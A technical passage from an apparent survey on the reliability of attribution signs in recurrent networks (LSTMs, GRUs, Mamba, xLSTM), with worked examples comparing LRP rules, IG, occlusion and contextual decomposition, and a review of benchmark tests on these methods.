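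*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, applied LIME and two versions of SHAP to the German Credit dataset. The three methods showed similar patterns for features such as loan length and size, but they didn't always give the same direction to the same range of a feature's values. The paper suggests that nonlinear boundaries, interactions and sparse data may explain the differences. One of the SHAP versions works only for models built from decision trees, so the result doesn't directly show how often the methods disagree on neural networks.

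*XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), a study of fairness in text models, likewise takes agreement between IG and SHAP as support for its conclusions. Agreement makes it less likely that a sign is a quirk of one method. But for any formula that contains only squares and products of two features, IG and Shapley values with the same baseline are always equal, as they were for "not good" and for $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, so their agreement adds no evidence. Both methods can also mislead a reader in the same way. In the previous section, both gave $-0.6$ to models A and B, although near the input the output of one model rises and that of the other falls.

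## Why are signs harder to read in recurrent networks?

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence or a patient's hourly measurements, one step at a time. At each step it combines the new input $x_t$ with a state $h_{t-1}$ that holds information from the earlier steps. The simplest version is

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

with the same weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ at every step. To apply an attribution method, an analyst unrolls the network, which means writing out one copy of the formula per step and feeding each copy's state into the next. A 20-word sentence then gives an ordinary network with 20 layers, each of which also receives one word. The output usually depends on the last state, so the first word acts on it through all 20 copies and the last word through only one. As a result, the same value can get a positive attribution at one step and a negative one at another.

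### Signs that change with age

A linear example without tanh shows this most clearly:

$$h_t = -0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

Suppose the output being explained is the last state. An input of 1 contributes $+1$ if it arrives at the last step, $-0.5$ if it arrives one step earlier, $+0.25$ two steps earlier and $-0.125$ three steps earlier. Because the model is linear, gradient times input gives these numbers, as do occlusion, IG and Shapley values with a zero baseline. No choice of method will give the input a single sign, because its actual effect on the output changes sign with each step further back it arrives.

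Analysts who want one number per sensor or column often add up its attributions over time. If the input is 1 at all four steps, the sum is 0.625. That is the correct joint effect of the four readings, but it hides the two readings that lowered the output. If a reading of 2 is followed by a reading of 1, the contributions are $-1$ and $+1$, so they sum to zero and the sensor appears to have had no influence.

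Attributions for text involve a second sum, because a network represents each word by a vector of numbers. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) add up the attributions of the vector's dimensions to get a score for the word. A word with contributions of $+3$ and $-2.9$ therefore gets the same score as a word with a single contribution of $+0.1$. This sum loses less useful information than the sum over time, because a single dimension rarely means anything to a reader. Even the sign of a dimension is arbitrary. If we reverse the sign of one dimension in every word's vector and of the weights attached to it, the predictions stay the same. The slope for that dimension changes sign, but the slope multiplied by the value does not. The sign of a plain slope therefore has little meaning for words, and readers have to rely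 on comparisons with a baseline.

Sometimes adding up attributions makes them easier to interpret. In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) applied LRP to a language model that had to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are" after "The keys on the table", and explained the difference between the two verbs' logits. The word "the" goes with both singular and plural nouns, yet it often received a large relevance that usually offset the noun's. In Hao's regression, each extra point of relevance for a noun went with a decrease of about 0.7 points for its "the". It would therefore be wrong to read a negative relevance for "the" as evidence for the other verb, and safer to interpret the sum for "the keys".

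### The LSTM, term by term

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a separate memory and three gates to the simple recurrent network. At each step it computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
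h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The cell input $g_t$ is the new content, which can be positive or negative. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory $c_t$, and the forget gate $f_t$ (distinct from the explained output $f$) sets how much of the old memory remains. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the state $h_t$.

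Suppose the old memory is 2, the forget gate 0.9, the cell input $-0.5$ and the input gate 0.8. The new memory is $1.8 - 0.4 = 1.4$. With an output gate of 0.5, the state is $0.5 \times \tanh(1.4) = 0.44$.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, trace what the memory retains of an early step, under the simplifying assumption that cell inputs don't depend on earlier states. The part of the final memory that comes from step $t$ is

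$$\Bigl(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Bigr) \odot i_t \odot g_t$$

Every factor except $g_t$ is positive, so a contribution on this path can shrink over time but can't change sign. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, 12% of the contribution is left after 20 steps. A full LSTM has other paths, because $h_{t-1}$ also enters the next cell input and all three gates. A negative weight in $U_g$ can reverse a contribution's sign, just as the $-0.5$ did in the linear example. One word can therefore affect the output through several paths with different signs, and its attribution is the net effect.

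### What sign does a gate get?

The sign of a gate's effect depends on the sign of the signal it multiplies. Suppose the old memory is $-2$ and the forget gate is 0.5, so their product is $-1$. Opening the gate to 0.6 lowers the product to $-1.2$. If the memory were $+2$, the same change would raise the product from 1 to 1.2. A word that opens a gate can therefore raise or lower the output, depending on what other words have put into the memory.

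Attribution methods also differ in how they divide the product between the gate and the signal. The table shows several rules applied to the gate of 0.5 and the signal of $-2$. Arras and colleagues compare the four LRP rules in their 2019 chapter.

| Rule | Gate | Signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| IG from zero | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| LRP-half (equal shares) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
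| LRP-prop (in proportion to the values) | +0.33 | −1.33 | −1 |
| LRP-abs (in proportion to the absolute values) | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1 |
| LRP-all (everything to the signal) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Gradient times input counts the product twice, because the slope for each factor is the other factor. If a signal passes through three gates in a row, the method counts the result four times. LRP-prop gives the gate a positive share, although opening it lowers the product. This happens because the rule divides each value by the sum of the two, here $-1.5$, even though the network multiplies them.

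The IG row treats the gate as an input that starts from 0. In practice, the analyst chooses a baseline for the words, which determines the gate's starting value. A sigmoid gate with a total input of zero is half open. If the gate stays at 0.5 while the signal moves from 0 to $-2$, IG gives the gate 0 and the signal $-1$, just as LRP-all does. If the gate instead closes steadily from 0.8 to 0.5, it gets $+0.3$ and the signal gets $-1.3$. The gate's positive sign is reasonable here, since closing it kept out some of a negative signal. If the gate opens steadily from 0.2 to 0.5, it gets $-0.3$ and the signal gets $-0.7$.

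### The case for LRP-all, and its cost

Arras and colleagues proposed LRP-all in 2017. They reasoned that the gate already takes effect when the network computes its prediction, because a nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) adopts the rule and describes gates as weights that change from step to step. Like ordinary weights, they pass relevance on but receive none.

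The 2019 chapter adds a mathematical argument. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the weighted sums that enter the gate and the signal unit. The chapter models the relevance of their product as

$$R(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,k$$

where $k$ is a constant. It then approximates this function by its slopes at the nearest point where the relevance is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the relevance is zero only when $z_s = 0$. The nearest such point is $(z_g, 0)$, with the gate left as it is. The two first-order terms of the Taylor expansion are

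$$R_g = \sigma'(z_g)\,\tanh(0)\,k\,(z_g - z_g) = 0, \qquad R_s = \sigma(z_g)\,k\,z_s$$

The gate gets no relevance. The signal's term is close to the full relevance when $z_s$ is small, since $\tanh(0.2) = 0.197$, but more than twice the full relevance at $z_s = 2$, since $\tanh(2) = 0.964$. LRP-all instead gives the signal exactly the available relevance. The excess changes the size of the term but not its sign, and it disappears if the signal unit is linear or a ReLU.

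This derivation is sound, but its conclusion depends on the reference point. With $(z_g, 0)$ as the reference, the attribution measures what the signal adds given the gate's current value and leaves out the effect of whatever set that value.

An input that acts only through gates therefore receives no relevance. Arras and colleagues show this with a simple game in which an agent moves left or right along a line, and coins earn a reward only if the agent has already picked up a moneybag. They trained a simplified LSTM to predict the total reward from the sequence of moves and events. The network learned to open an input gate when the agent picked up the moneybag, and to count coins after that. LRP-all gave relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag, even though the reward would have been zero without it. LRP-prop and LRP-half gave relevance to the moneybag and the moves that led to it,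 but a small part of the relevance stayed inside the LSTM instead of reaching the inputs.

Despite this weakness, LRP-all did far better than the other three LRP rules when the same researchers deleted words from movie reviews, and it is still used. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) apply it to products in the gated recurrent units and attention layers of networks that predict, for example, who will become infected in an epidemic.

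A word can still change sign with its context under LRP-all. When Arras and colleagues explained the class "very negative" for a set of movie reviews, negations such as "not" had negative relevance before "waste" or "horrible" and positive relevance before "worth", "funny" or "good". Both signs make sense, since "not horrible" is milder than "horrible" and "not funny" is a complaint. LRP-all assigns no relevance to gates, so the relevance must have reached "not" through memories and cell inputs. If part of the negation worked by closing a gate, the heatmap doesn't show that part.

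Another option is to change the network so that the problem doesn't arise. The 2019 chapter proposes an LSTM with its forget gate fixed at 1 and cell inputs that are always positive, so the memory can only grow and contributions to it can't cancel. New inputs enter only through the cell input, and the gates depend only on earlier outputs. Any negative sign can then arise only after the memory, for example from a negative output weight. The moneybag network had this design, without an output gate, which shows that the design alone doesn't solve the problem of gates. The researchers also expect that such a network may need more memory cells for the same task.

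### Saturated units

A tanh or sigmoid unit saturates when its total input is far from zero. Its output is then close to a limit and hardly changes when the input changes. For example, if a tanh unit receives contributions of 5 and $-2$, its total input is 3, its output is 0.995 and its slope is only 0.0099.

| Method | Contribution of 5 | Contribution of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +0.049 | −0.020 |
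| Occlusion | +1.959 | −0.005 |
| IG and LRP | +1.658 | −0.663 |
| Shapley values | +1.480 | −0.484 |

The signs agree, but the second contribution looks negligible under occlusion and substantial under LRP. LRP doesn't account for the flattening. According to *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), it passes a unit's relevance through the activation function unchanged and then divides it among the inputs. Hao gives the example of a person who has two jobs and pays tax on the total. LRP splits the after-tax income in proportion to each job's pay before tax, whatever the tax function is. This convention is reasonable, but the split doesn't show how the person's income would change if they quit one job.

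Saturation can also reverse a sign if an input acts through two paths and only one of them is saturated. Take

$$f(x) = \tanh(3x) - 0.1x$$

at $x = 1$, where the output is 0.895. With a zero baseline, IG and occlusion both give $+0.895$. The slope is $0.030 - 0.1 = -0.070$, because the first path has gone flat and only the second still responds. The slope is correct for small changes, but it misses the path that produced nearly all of the output. In an LSTM, the saturated path could be a cell input and the responsive one a gate.

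Gates also saturate. The slope of a sigmoid gate is 0.25 when the gate is half open and 0.02 when it is 98% open. Gradient times input therefore assigns very little attribution to the words that keep a gate almost fully open, even though it assigns the gate itself a full share of the product. In an unrolled network, these small slopes multiply from step to step, so an early word can have an attribution near zero for this reason alone.

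### Deleting a word or zeroing its vector

Hiding a pixel in an image leaves all the others in place. In a sequence, an analyst can either replace a word's vector with zeros or delete the word and close the gap, and these two methods can give opposite signs. In the linear example, the inputs 1, 1, 1 produce the states 1, 0.5 and 0.75. Setting the middle input to zero changes the last state to 1.25, so the removal effect is $0.75 - 1.25 = -0.5$. Deleting the middle input leaves the sequence 1, 1, whose last state is 0.5, so the removal effect is $0.75 - 0.5 = +0.25$.

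Zeroing the middle input removes only its contribution of $-0.5$. Deleting it also moves the first input one step closer to the end of the sequence, which changes that input's contribution from $+0.25$ to $-0.5$. The deletion result is correct for the shorter sequence, but it combines the effect of removing a word with the effect of moving its neighbours.

Zeroing isn't neutral either, because an LSTM that receives a vector of zeros still performs a full step. It computes its gates from the biases and the previous state, erases part of its memory and may write something new. Such a vector probably never appeared in training. Arras and colleagues preferred deletion in their tests because it gives more natural text, though sometimes with broken grammar, and they report that zeroing gave similar results. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) had trouble finding a baseline for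 IG on an LSTM, and settled on a sequence of full stops after long experimentation and advice from IG's creators.

### Splitting the state into one term per word

Some methods use the structure of a recurrent network directly. The most obvious is to credit each word with the change in the state when it arrives, $h_t - h_{t-1}$. But part of that change may come from the network forgetting earlier words. Suppose the first word brings the state to 4, and the second adds nothing while the network retains half of its state. The state falls to 2, so the second word gets an attribution of $-2$.

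Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, correct for this. They write the update as

$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde h_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the old state that remains and $\tilde h_t$ is what the new word adds. If $W_c$ holds the weights that turn the last state into the logit of class $c$, the score of word $t$ is

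$$S(x_t) = W_c\Bigl[\Bigl(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \alpha_k\Bigr) \odot \tilde h_t\Bigr]$$

The product is the share of the word's addition that remains at the end. The method finds $\tilde h_t$ by subtracting the retained part of the old state, $\alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}$, from the new state. In the example, with an output weight of 1, the first word gets $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ and the second gets $2 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0$.

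The formula is exact for a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with two gates and no separate memory. In a GRU, $\alpha_t$ is the update gate. For an LSTM, Du and colleagues approximate the memory by $h_t / o_t$, which ignores the tanh, and obtain $\alpha_t = f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$. Unlike a gate value, this $\alpha_t$ can exceed 1. If the forget gate is 0.9 and the output gate rises from 0.3 to 0.9, $\alpha_t$ is 2.7, so the method treats the old state as having grown.

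The scores add up to the logit (apart from any output bias), but this doesn't show that they divide it correctly among the words. If the initial state is zero, the sum is correct for any $\alpha_t$, because each word's subtracted term cancels the term left over from the previous word. The first approach also passes this check, since it is the case where $\alpha_t$ is always 1.

The method also doesn't attribute forgetting to any word, so, like LRP-all, it assigns 0 to a word that acts only through a gate. In the example, the second word gets 0 even if it closed the gate and erased half of the state. If the network would have kept the whole state after a zero vector, the second word's removal effect is $-2$, the value that the correction removed.

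The order of reading also affects the signs. In the "not good" example, the score was $-0.5$ after "not" and $-2$ after the whole phrase. If the network retains everything, "not" gets $-0.5$ and "good" gets $-1.5$, because the later word's score includes the entire interaction. A network that read the phrase backwards and gave the same scores would assign "good" $+2$ and "not" $-4$. Either way, the words' scores add up to the phrase's score of $-2$.

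### Separating a phrase from its context

Contextual decomposition, the method that Murdoch and colleagues introduced, splits every state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ comes from a chosen phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ includes everything that involves other words. The phrase's score is $W\beta_T$, where $W$ is the matrix of output weights.

To split a gate, the method must first divide a sigmoid's output among its input terms. It does this with Shapley values, which divide the output of the saturated tanh unit above into $+1.480$ and $-0.484$.

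The gate and the signal are now both sums, so multiplying them gives a separate term for each combination of their parts. Suppose the gate of 0.5 consists of 0.3 from the phrase and 0.2 from the rest, and the signal of $-2$ consists of $+1$ from the phrase and $-3$ from the rest.

| | Signal from phrase (+1) | Signal from rest (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate from phrase (0.3) | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Gate from rest (0.2) | +0.2 | −0.6 |

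The four terms add up to $-1$. Only the $+0.3$ in the top left comes from the phrase alone, so it goes to $\beta$, and the other three go to $\gamma$. Terms that combine the phrase with a bias also go to $\beta$. The method doesn't split the output gate, because Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting it did not improve the results.

In this example the phrase gets a positive score, but it also opens the gate for a strongly negative signal. If removing the phrase took away exactly its two parts, the product would rise from $-1$ to $-0.6$. The removal effect is therefore $-0.4$, which has the opposite sign to the score. A positive score here means the phrase carries positive content of its own, but it may still have lowered the output in this sentence.

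The same distinction applies to the main example in *Beyond Word Importance*, a review containing the phrase "used to be my favorite". Contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative. Gradient times input, IG, occlusion and an earlier decomposition rated "favorite" as negative or neutral, which Murdoch and colleagues regard as a failure. They are right if the goal is to learn what sentiment the network attaches to the word. But in this phrase, "favorite" may well have made the prediction more negative, as "good" did after "not", and then a negative sign from occlusion would be correct.

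The method can also measure the interaction itself, using the same subtraction as in the "not good" example. This measurement is more informative than either word's sign because it doesn't assign the interaction to just one of the words.

### Mamba and xLSTM

Newer recurrent models also multiply signals by values that depend on the input. Mamba, a model that researchers use for text and images as a faster alternative to transformers on long sequences, updates its state by

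$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The network computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input, so they work like gates. It then multiplies $y_t$ by an output gate, the SiLU function $z\,\sigma(z)$. Unlike an LSTM gate, this one can be larger than 1 or slightly negative, so it can reverse a sign. At $z = -1$, for example, it is $-0.27$, which turns a signal of $-2$ into $+0.54$. It also equals zero at $z = 0$, so the Taylor argument for LRP-all doesn't carry over, because that argument relied on a gate that never reaches zero.

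Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, start from gradient times input and find that it counts the product at the output gate twice, as it does in an LSTM. They repair this by treating half of the product as a constant when they compute slopes:

$$y = 0.5\,(z_A z_B) + 0.5\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{constant}}$$

Here $z_A$ is the signal and $z_B$ the gate. At the output gate, MambaLRP halves each slope, so each factor gets half of the product. Inside the state update, it holds $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant, which gives everything to the signal and is equivalent to LRP-all. A word that only makes the model keep or drop earlier content therefore still gets no relevance through the state update.

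They tested both decisions by removing features in order of relevance and measuring how well the order predicted the change in the output. Equal shares did better, scoring 1.98 on movie reviews and 4.72 on ImageNet, against 1.58 and 3.59 when the whole product went to the signal. Letting $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ vary again lowered the score on reviews much more, to 0.58. These scores depend on the order of the features and don't test signs separately. Equal shares had worked badly on LSTMs, where LRP-half did hardly better than random in the word-deletion test. They may work better in Mamba because the two factors at its output gate are more alike, since both carry content and neither has to lie between 0 and 1.

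xLSTM, an extension of the LSTM from 2024, raises a different problem. In one of its two cell types, the input gate is an exponential, which is always positive but can exceed 1. The cell divides its memory by a running total of the gate values, so the result is a weighted average of past signals. Suppose that the average so far is $+3$ with a total weight of 2, the forget gate is 1 and a new signal of $+2$ arrives. With an input gate of 1, the new average is $(6 + 2)/3 = 2.67$. With an input gate of 2, it is $(6 + 4)/4 = 2.5$. Opening the gate for a positive signal lowered the result, because the signal was below the average. In such a cell, the effect of opening the gate has the sign of the difference between the signal and the average so far. A rule for products alone would miss this, because the gate also appears in the denominator.

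## How well do attribution signs hold up in tests on recurrent networks?

Attribution signs hold up well on a few simple tasks, but every method failed at least one of the LSTM tests described below. Researchers can check a sign only if they know the right answer independently. They can train a network on a task such as subtraction, where one number must count negatively, or set a network's weights by hand so that each input's effect is known. With networks trained on ordinary text, they can delete words and see whether the output changes in the direction the signs imply. Most of these tests date from 2019 and 2020, when LSTMs were a standard choice for text.

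### Subtracting two numbers

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* describes LSTMs that add or subtract two numbers. The input is a sequence of steps, each with two entries. At most steps, one entry holds a random number that the network should ignore. At two steps, the number is in the other entry, and the network has to output the sum or difference of these two numbers. In subtraction, the second number should get a negative attribution, and all the other steps should get zero.

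The networks were tiny, with one memory cell and 17 adjustable parameters. For each task, the researchers kept 50 networks with a mean squared error below 0.0001 and tested them on 2,500 new sequences of 13 or 14 steps. Only about a third of the networks trained on subtraction met this threshold. The table shows the correlation between each number and its attribution, averaged over the 50 networks. A perfect method would score 1 in the first two columns and $-1$ in the third.

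| Method | Addition, second number | Subtraction, first number | Subtraction, second number | Subtraction, share of attribution on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% |
| LRP-all | 1.00 | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49% |
| LRP-half | 0.51 | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42% |
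| LRP-abs | 0.12 | 0.012 | −0.230 | 15% |
| LRP-prop | 0.10 | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15% |

Four methods are almost perfect on addition, but only gradient times input and LRP-all also succeed on subtraction. Subtraction, unlike addition, requires the network to remember which number came first, and it uses its gates to do so. LRP-abs and LRP-prop put about 15% of the attribution on the two numbers, which is no better than chance, since spreading it evenly over the 13 or 14 steps would give about the same share.

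The researchers suspect that contextual decomposition fails because saturated gates make its split inaccurate. Occlusion fails because every training sequence contained two numbers, so the network never learned what to output for one. Suppose the numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, so the output is 0.3. Occlusion gives the second number the expected $-0.6$ only if the network outputs 0.9 when that number is missing. If it outputs 0.2 instead, the second number gets $0.3 - 0.2 = +0.1$. This is the correct removal effect for that network, but it counts as an error here because the expected answer comes from the subtraction formula, which the network follows only on inputs like those in its training data.

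A correlation of $-1$ doesn't strictly prove that the attributions are negative. All the numbers in the subtraction task lie between 0.5 and 1, so an attribution of 1.5 minus the second number would always be positive and still have a correlation of exactly $-1$ with that number. The researchers also checked whether the two attributions add up to the output. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for gradient times input and LRP-all. For the other methods it was 0.04 to 0.05, about what it would be if both attributions were always zero. This makes a large constant error in the second number's attribution unlikely for the two successful methods, unless the first number's attribution had an equal and opposite error. The published results don't include a direct count of correct signs.

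Arras and colleagues report that LRP-all does worse on these tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells, though they give no figures. They suspect that larger networks store some of the numbers' values in their gates, which receive no relevance under LRP-all. They regard passing the task as necessary for a method but not enough to show that it works on complex networks. The language networks discussed below have between 60 and 650 units per layer, so success with one memory cell is weak evidence about them.

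### LSTMs built by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of several LSTMs by hand instead of training them. The simplest network detects whether a string has more a's than b's. It has one memory cell, and its gates are almost fully open. Each a adds 0.462 to the memory and each b subtracts 0.462. The logit for "true" is the tanh of the final memory, and the logit for "false" is always 0.216. Attributions for the "true" logit should therefore be positive for every a and negative for every b.

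We can calculate the attributions for short strings from these formulas (leaving out LRP's small stabilising number):

| Method | "aaabb": each a | "aaabb": each b | "aabbb": each a | "aabbb": each b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | +0.320 | −0.320 | +0.320 | −0.320 |
| Occlusion | +0.432 | −0.296 | +0.296 | −0.432 |
| IG | +0.432 | −0.432 | +0.432 | −0.432 |
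| LRP | +0.432 | −0.432 | 0 | 0, 0, −0.432 |

Gradient times input, occlusion and IG get every sign right. The slope fails because it gives every letter a score of zero. The network receives an a as the pair $(1, 0)$ and a b as $(0, 1)$. Hao scores a letter by adding the slopes for the two entries, which are $+0.320$ and $-0.320$ whichever letter is present.

LRP fails whenever the a's and b's cancel partway through. In "aabbb", the memory returns to 0 after four letters. LRP divides the final memory between the old memory, which is 0, and the last letter's contribution of $-0.462$, so the last b gets the whole score and the four earlier letters get zero. Hao tested this explanation by closing the gates slightly, so that the memory didn't return exactly to zero. These zero scores appeared in 99.8% of test strings with gates more than 99.99% open, but in only 22% with gates 99.9% open. The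 network classified every test string correctly at both settings, so the change affected how often these zero scores appeared without affecting accuracy.

If the analyst explains the logit for "false" instead, every letter gets zero under all five methods. This is correct, because that logit is a constant. LRP, whose relevances sum to the output, assigns the whole 0.216 to the constant. But someone who wants to know why the network answered "false" to "aabbb" would learn nothing from these zeros, even though the letters fully determine the answer. Explaining the logit for "false" minus the logit for "true" solves the problem, since it makes each b positive and each a negative.

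The methods did worse on Hao's other tasks. In one, the network has to detect whether a string contains an a followed later by a b, or one of three similar pairs. Hao built two networks whose answers match on every string. One uses counters, and the other moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. For "acb", the a and the b should get nonzero scores and the c should get zero.

In the counter network, LRP gives a positive score to the b and zero to the a. The a only allows a later b to increase a counter, so LRP misses it for much the same reason that LRP-all missed the moneybag. Occlusion and gradient times input give nonzero scores to both letters in "acb", but give zero to both a's in "aacb". Removing either a leaves the other to form the pair, so zero is the correct effect of removing one a, even though the network needs at least one.

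In the state network, the slope, gradient times input and LRP give nonzero scores only to the last letter, and Hao found no pattern in the IG scores. Occlusion gives the irrelevant c in "acb" a nonzero score because replacing a letter with zeros returns this network to its starting state. Zeroing the c therefore also erases the effect of the a, and the output is the same as for "b" alone.

Hao also repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until none of the pairs remained. On average, this took deleting 43% of the string in the best possible order and 96% in a random order. On the counter network, it took 48% with IG and 62% to 66% with occlusion, LRP and gradient times input. On the state network, it took 53% with occlusion, and the other four methods did barely better than random or no better. An analyst who sees only a trained network's answers can't tell which of these two designs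 it resembles.

Hao's last network reads a string of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket should come next. The gradient-based methods gave zeros everywhere because the network's units are saturated. LRP highlighted the matching bracket but also gave negative scores to unclosed brackets of the other type. To find the most recent unclosed bracket, the network adds up its stored brackets with weights that double at each position, counting "(" as $+1$ and "[" as $-1$. If it has stored "(" and then "[", the sum is $1 - 2 = -1$, and the negative sign means that "[" is the most recent. The "(" pushes the sum toward the other answer, so its negative score is accurate. But the later bracket always outweighs it, so removing the "(" wouldn't change the prediction.

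The main weakness of these tests is their artificial networks. Hao set the gates much closer to fully open than training probably would, which particularly disadvantages gradient-based methods. The networks are still useful as counterexamples because we know what they do, so a wrong heatmap can't be explained by a misunderstanding of the network.

### Deleting words from movie reviews

For a more realistic test, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* used an LSTM that sorts movie-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The LSTM chose the right class for 46.3% of full sentences. The researchers explained the score of the true class for 1,849 sentences with at least ten words, then deleted up to three words from each.

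The researchers deleted words from each sentence in order of attribution. For sentences the network had classified correctly, they started with the highest attributions and expected accuracy to fall. For misclassified sentences, they started with the lowest attributions, which were mostly negative, and expected accuracy to rise. They scaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion measured on probabilities scores 100.

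| Method | Highest attributions deleted first | Lowest attributions deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (probability) | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion (logit) | 96 | 50 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
| Squared slope | 35 | −18 |

LRP-all and contextual decomposition were almost as good as occlusion at finding words that supported the correct class, but much worse at finding words that counted against it. The choice of output probably explains much of the gap. Occlusion's score fell from 100 to 50 when it measured the change in the logit instead of the probability, because a word can raise the true class's logit while raising a rival's even more. LRP-all, which also explains the logit, scored 49. The squared slope did worse than random in the last column because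 it has no negative values, so its lowest scores belong to unimportant words.

The scale favours occlusion, which already measures the effect of removing a word. The test also checks only how the attributions rank the words, so adding the same amount to every attribution would leave the scores unchanged, even if it made every negative sign positive.

### What happens to "good" after a negation

The same researchers used LRP-all to examine the signs of negated words. They combined positive words such as "good" with negations and kept the 213 two-word phrases that the network classified as negative. For the class "negative", the average relevance was $+2.5$ for the negation and $-1.4$ for the positive word. When they added an amplifier, as in "not very good", the averages were $+2.74$ for the negation, $-0.34$ for the amplifier and $-2.00$ for the positive word.

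So the positive word still counts against "negative", even though the network classifies the whole phrase as negative. The researchers find this pattern intuitive, because the negation makes the phrase negative. But the sign doesn't predict what happens if we remove the positive word. The researchers kept only negations that the network classifies as neutral on their own. If "never" is neutral and "never good" is negative, then adding "good" must have raised the logit for "negative" relative to that for "neutral". The removal effect of "good" on that difference is therefore positive, while its relevance for "negative" is $-1.4$. The two numbers measure different things, as they did for "not good" earlier.

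The average signs also come from a favourable selection of phrases, in which the network handled the negation as a person would expect. The researchers dropped any negation word that made fewer than 40% of its phrases negative, which left "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor". Before this filtering, the network classified 26% of the phrases as neutral and 14% as positive. They also tried negating negative words, but excluded those phrases because only 1% became neutral.

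Agreement with human judgement is a poor test of an attribution method when the network itself doesn't judge the text as a person would. The network rated "never a must-see film" very positive, although it did respond to "neither" in the same position. A heatmap that gave "never" a strong negative effect on the "very positive" score would look right to most readers but misrepresent the network. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* raises a similar objection to an earlier test of contextual decomposition, which compared a word's score in an LSTM with its weight in a model that ignores word order. The two may differ only because the LSTM took the context into account.

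### Larger language networks

In the study of verb agreement mentioned earlier, Hao applied LRP to an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on English Wikipedia. Grammar determines which noun should control the verb, so the attributions can be partly checked. In short sentences such as "The senators laugh", the network always scored the correct verb form higher, but the subject noun had the largest relevance in only 65% of cases, and in 16% to 56% of cases for the other sentence types. The check compares absolute values, so it doesn't test signs.

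The signs could also mislead, because in 22% of cases the positive relevance of "the" outweighed the negative relevance of its noun. In sentences such as "The senator knows many different foreign languages and is", the subject noun tended to have a slightly negative relevance for the correct singular verb. A reader who looked only at "senator" would wrongly conclude that the subject favoured "are".

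Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019), in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, tested LRP on a network with about 21 million parameters that summarizes news articles. The network uses LSTMs and an attention mechanism, which weights different parts of the article as the network writes each word. The researchers used the LRP-all rule to make a separate heatmap for each of the first 50 words of a summary. For any one article, the heatmaps were almost identical, even for words as different as "the" and "investigation".

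To get a single ranking of the article's words for testing the heatmaps, they averaged each word's absolute relevance over the 50 heatmaps, reasoning that a word with negative relevance still affects the summary. They also tried keeping the signs or reducing the weight of negative values, but absolute values seemed to work best. The test could therefore show whether a word mattered, but not whether a word with negative relevance made a summary word less likely.

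The results were mixed. For one article, deleting the 7% of words with the highest relevance made the network repeat its marker for unknown words, while deleting the lowest 7% left a readable summary. For another article, there was no clear difference between the two deletions. Tuckey and colleagues give examples of both outcomes but don't report how often each occurred. The summaries were also poor to begin with, which makes damage harder to judge. The researchers found nothing in how the heatmaps looked that would have shown which one to trust.

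They suggest that the heatmaps look alike because most of the information reaches the summary through a route that hardly changes from word to word. Another possible cause is that they explained each word's logit separately. If part of the article raised the logits of many words, it would appear in every heatmap. Explaining the difference between two candidate words' logits, as in the verb study, would remove that shared effect.

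### Later tests on time series

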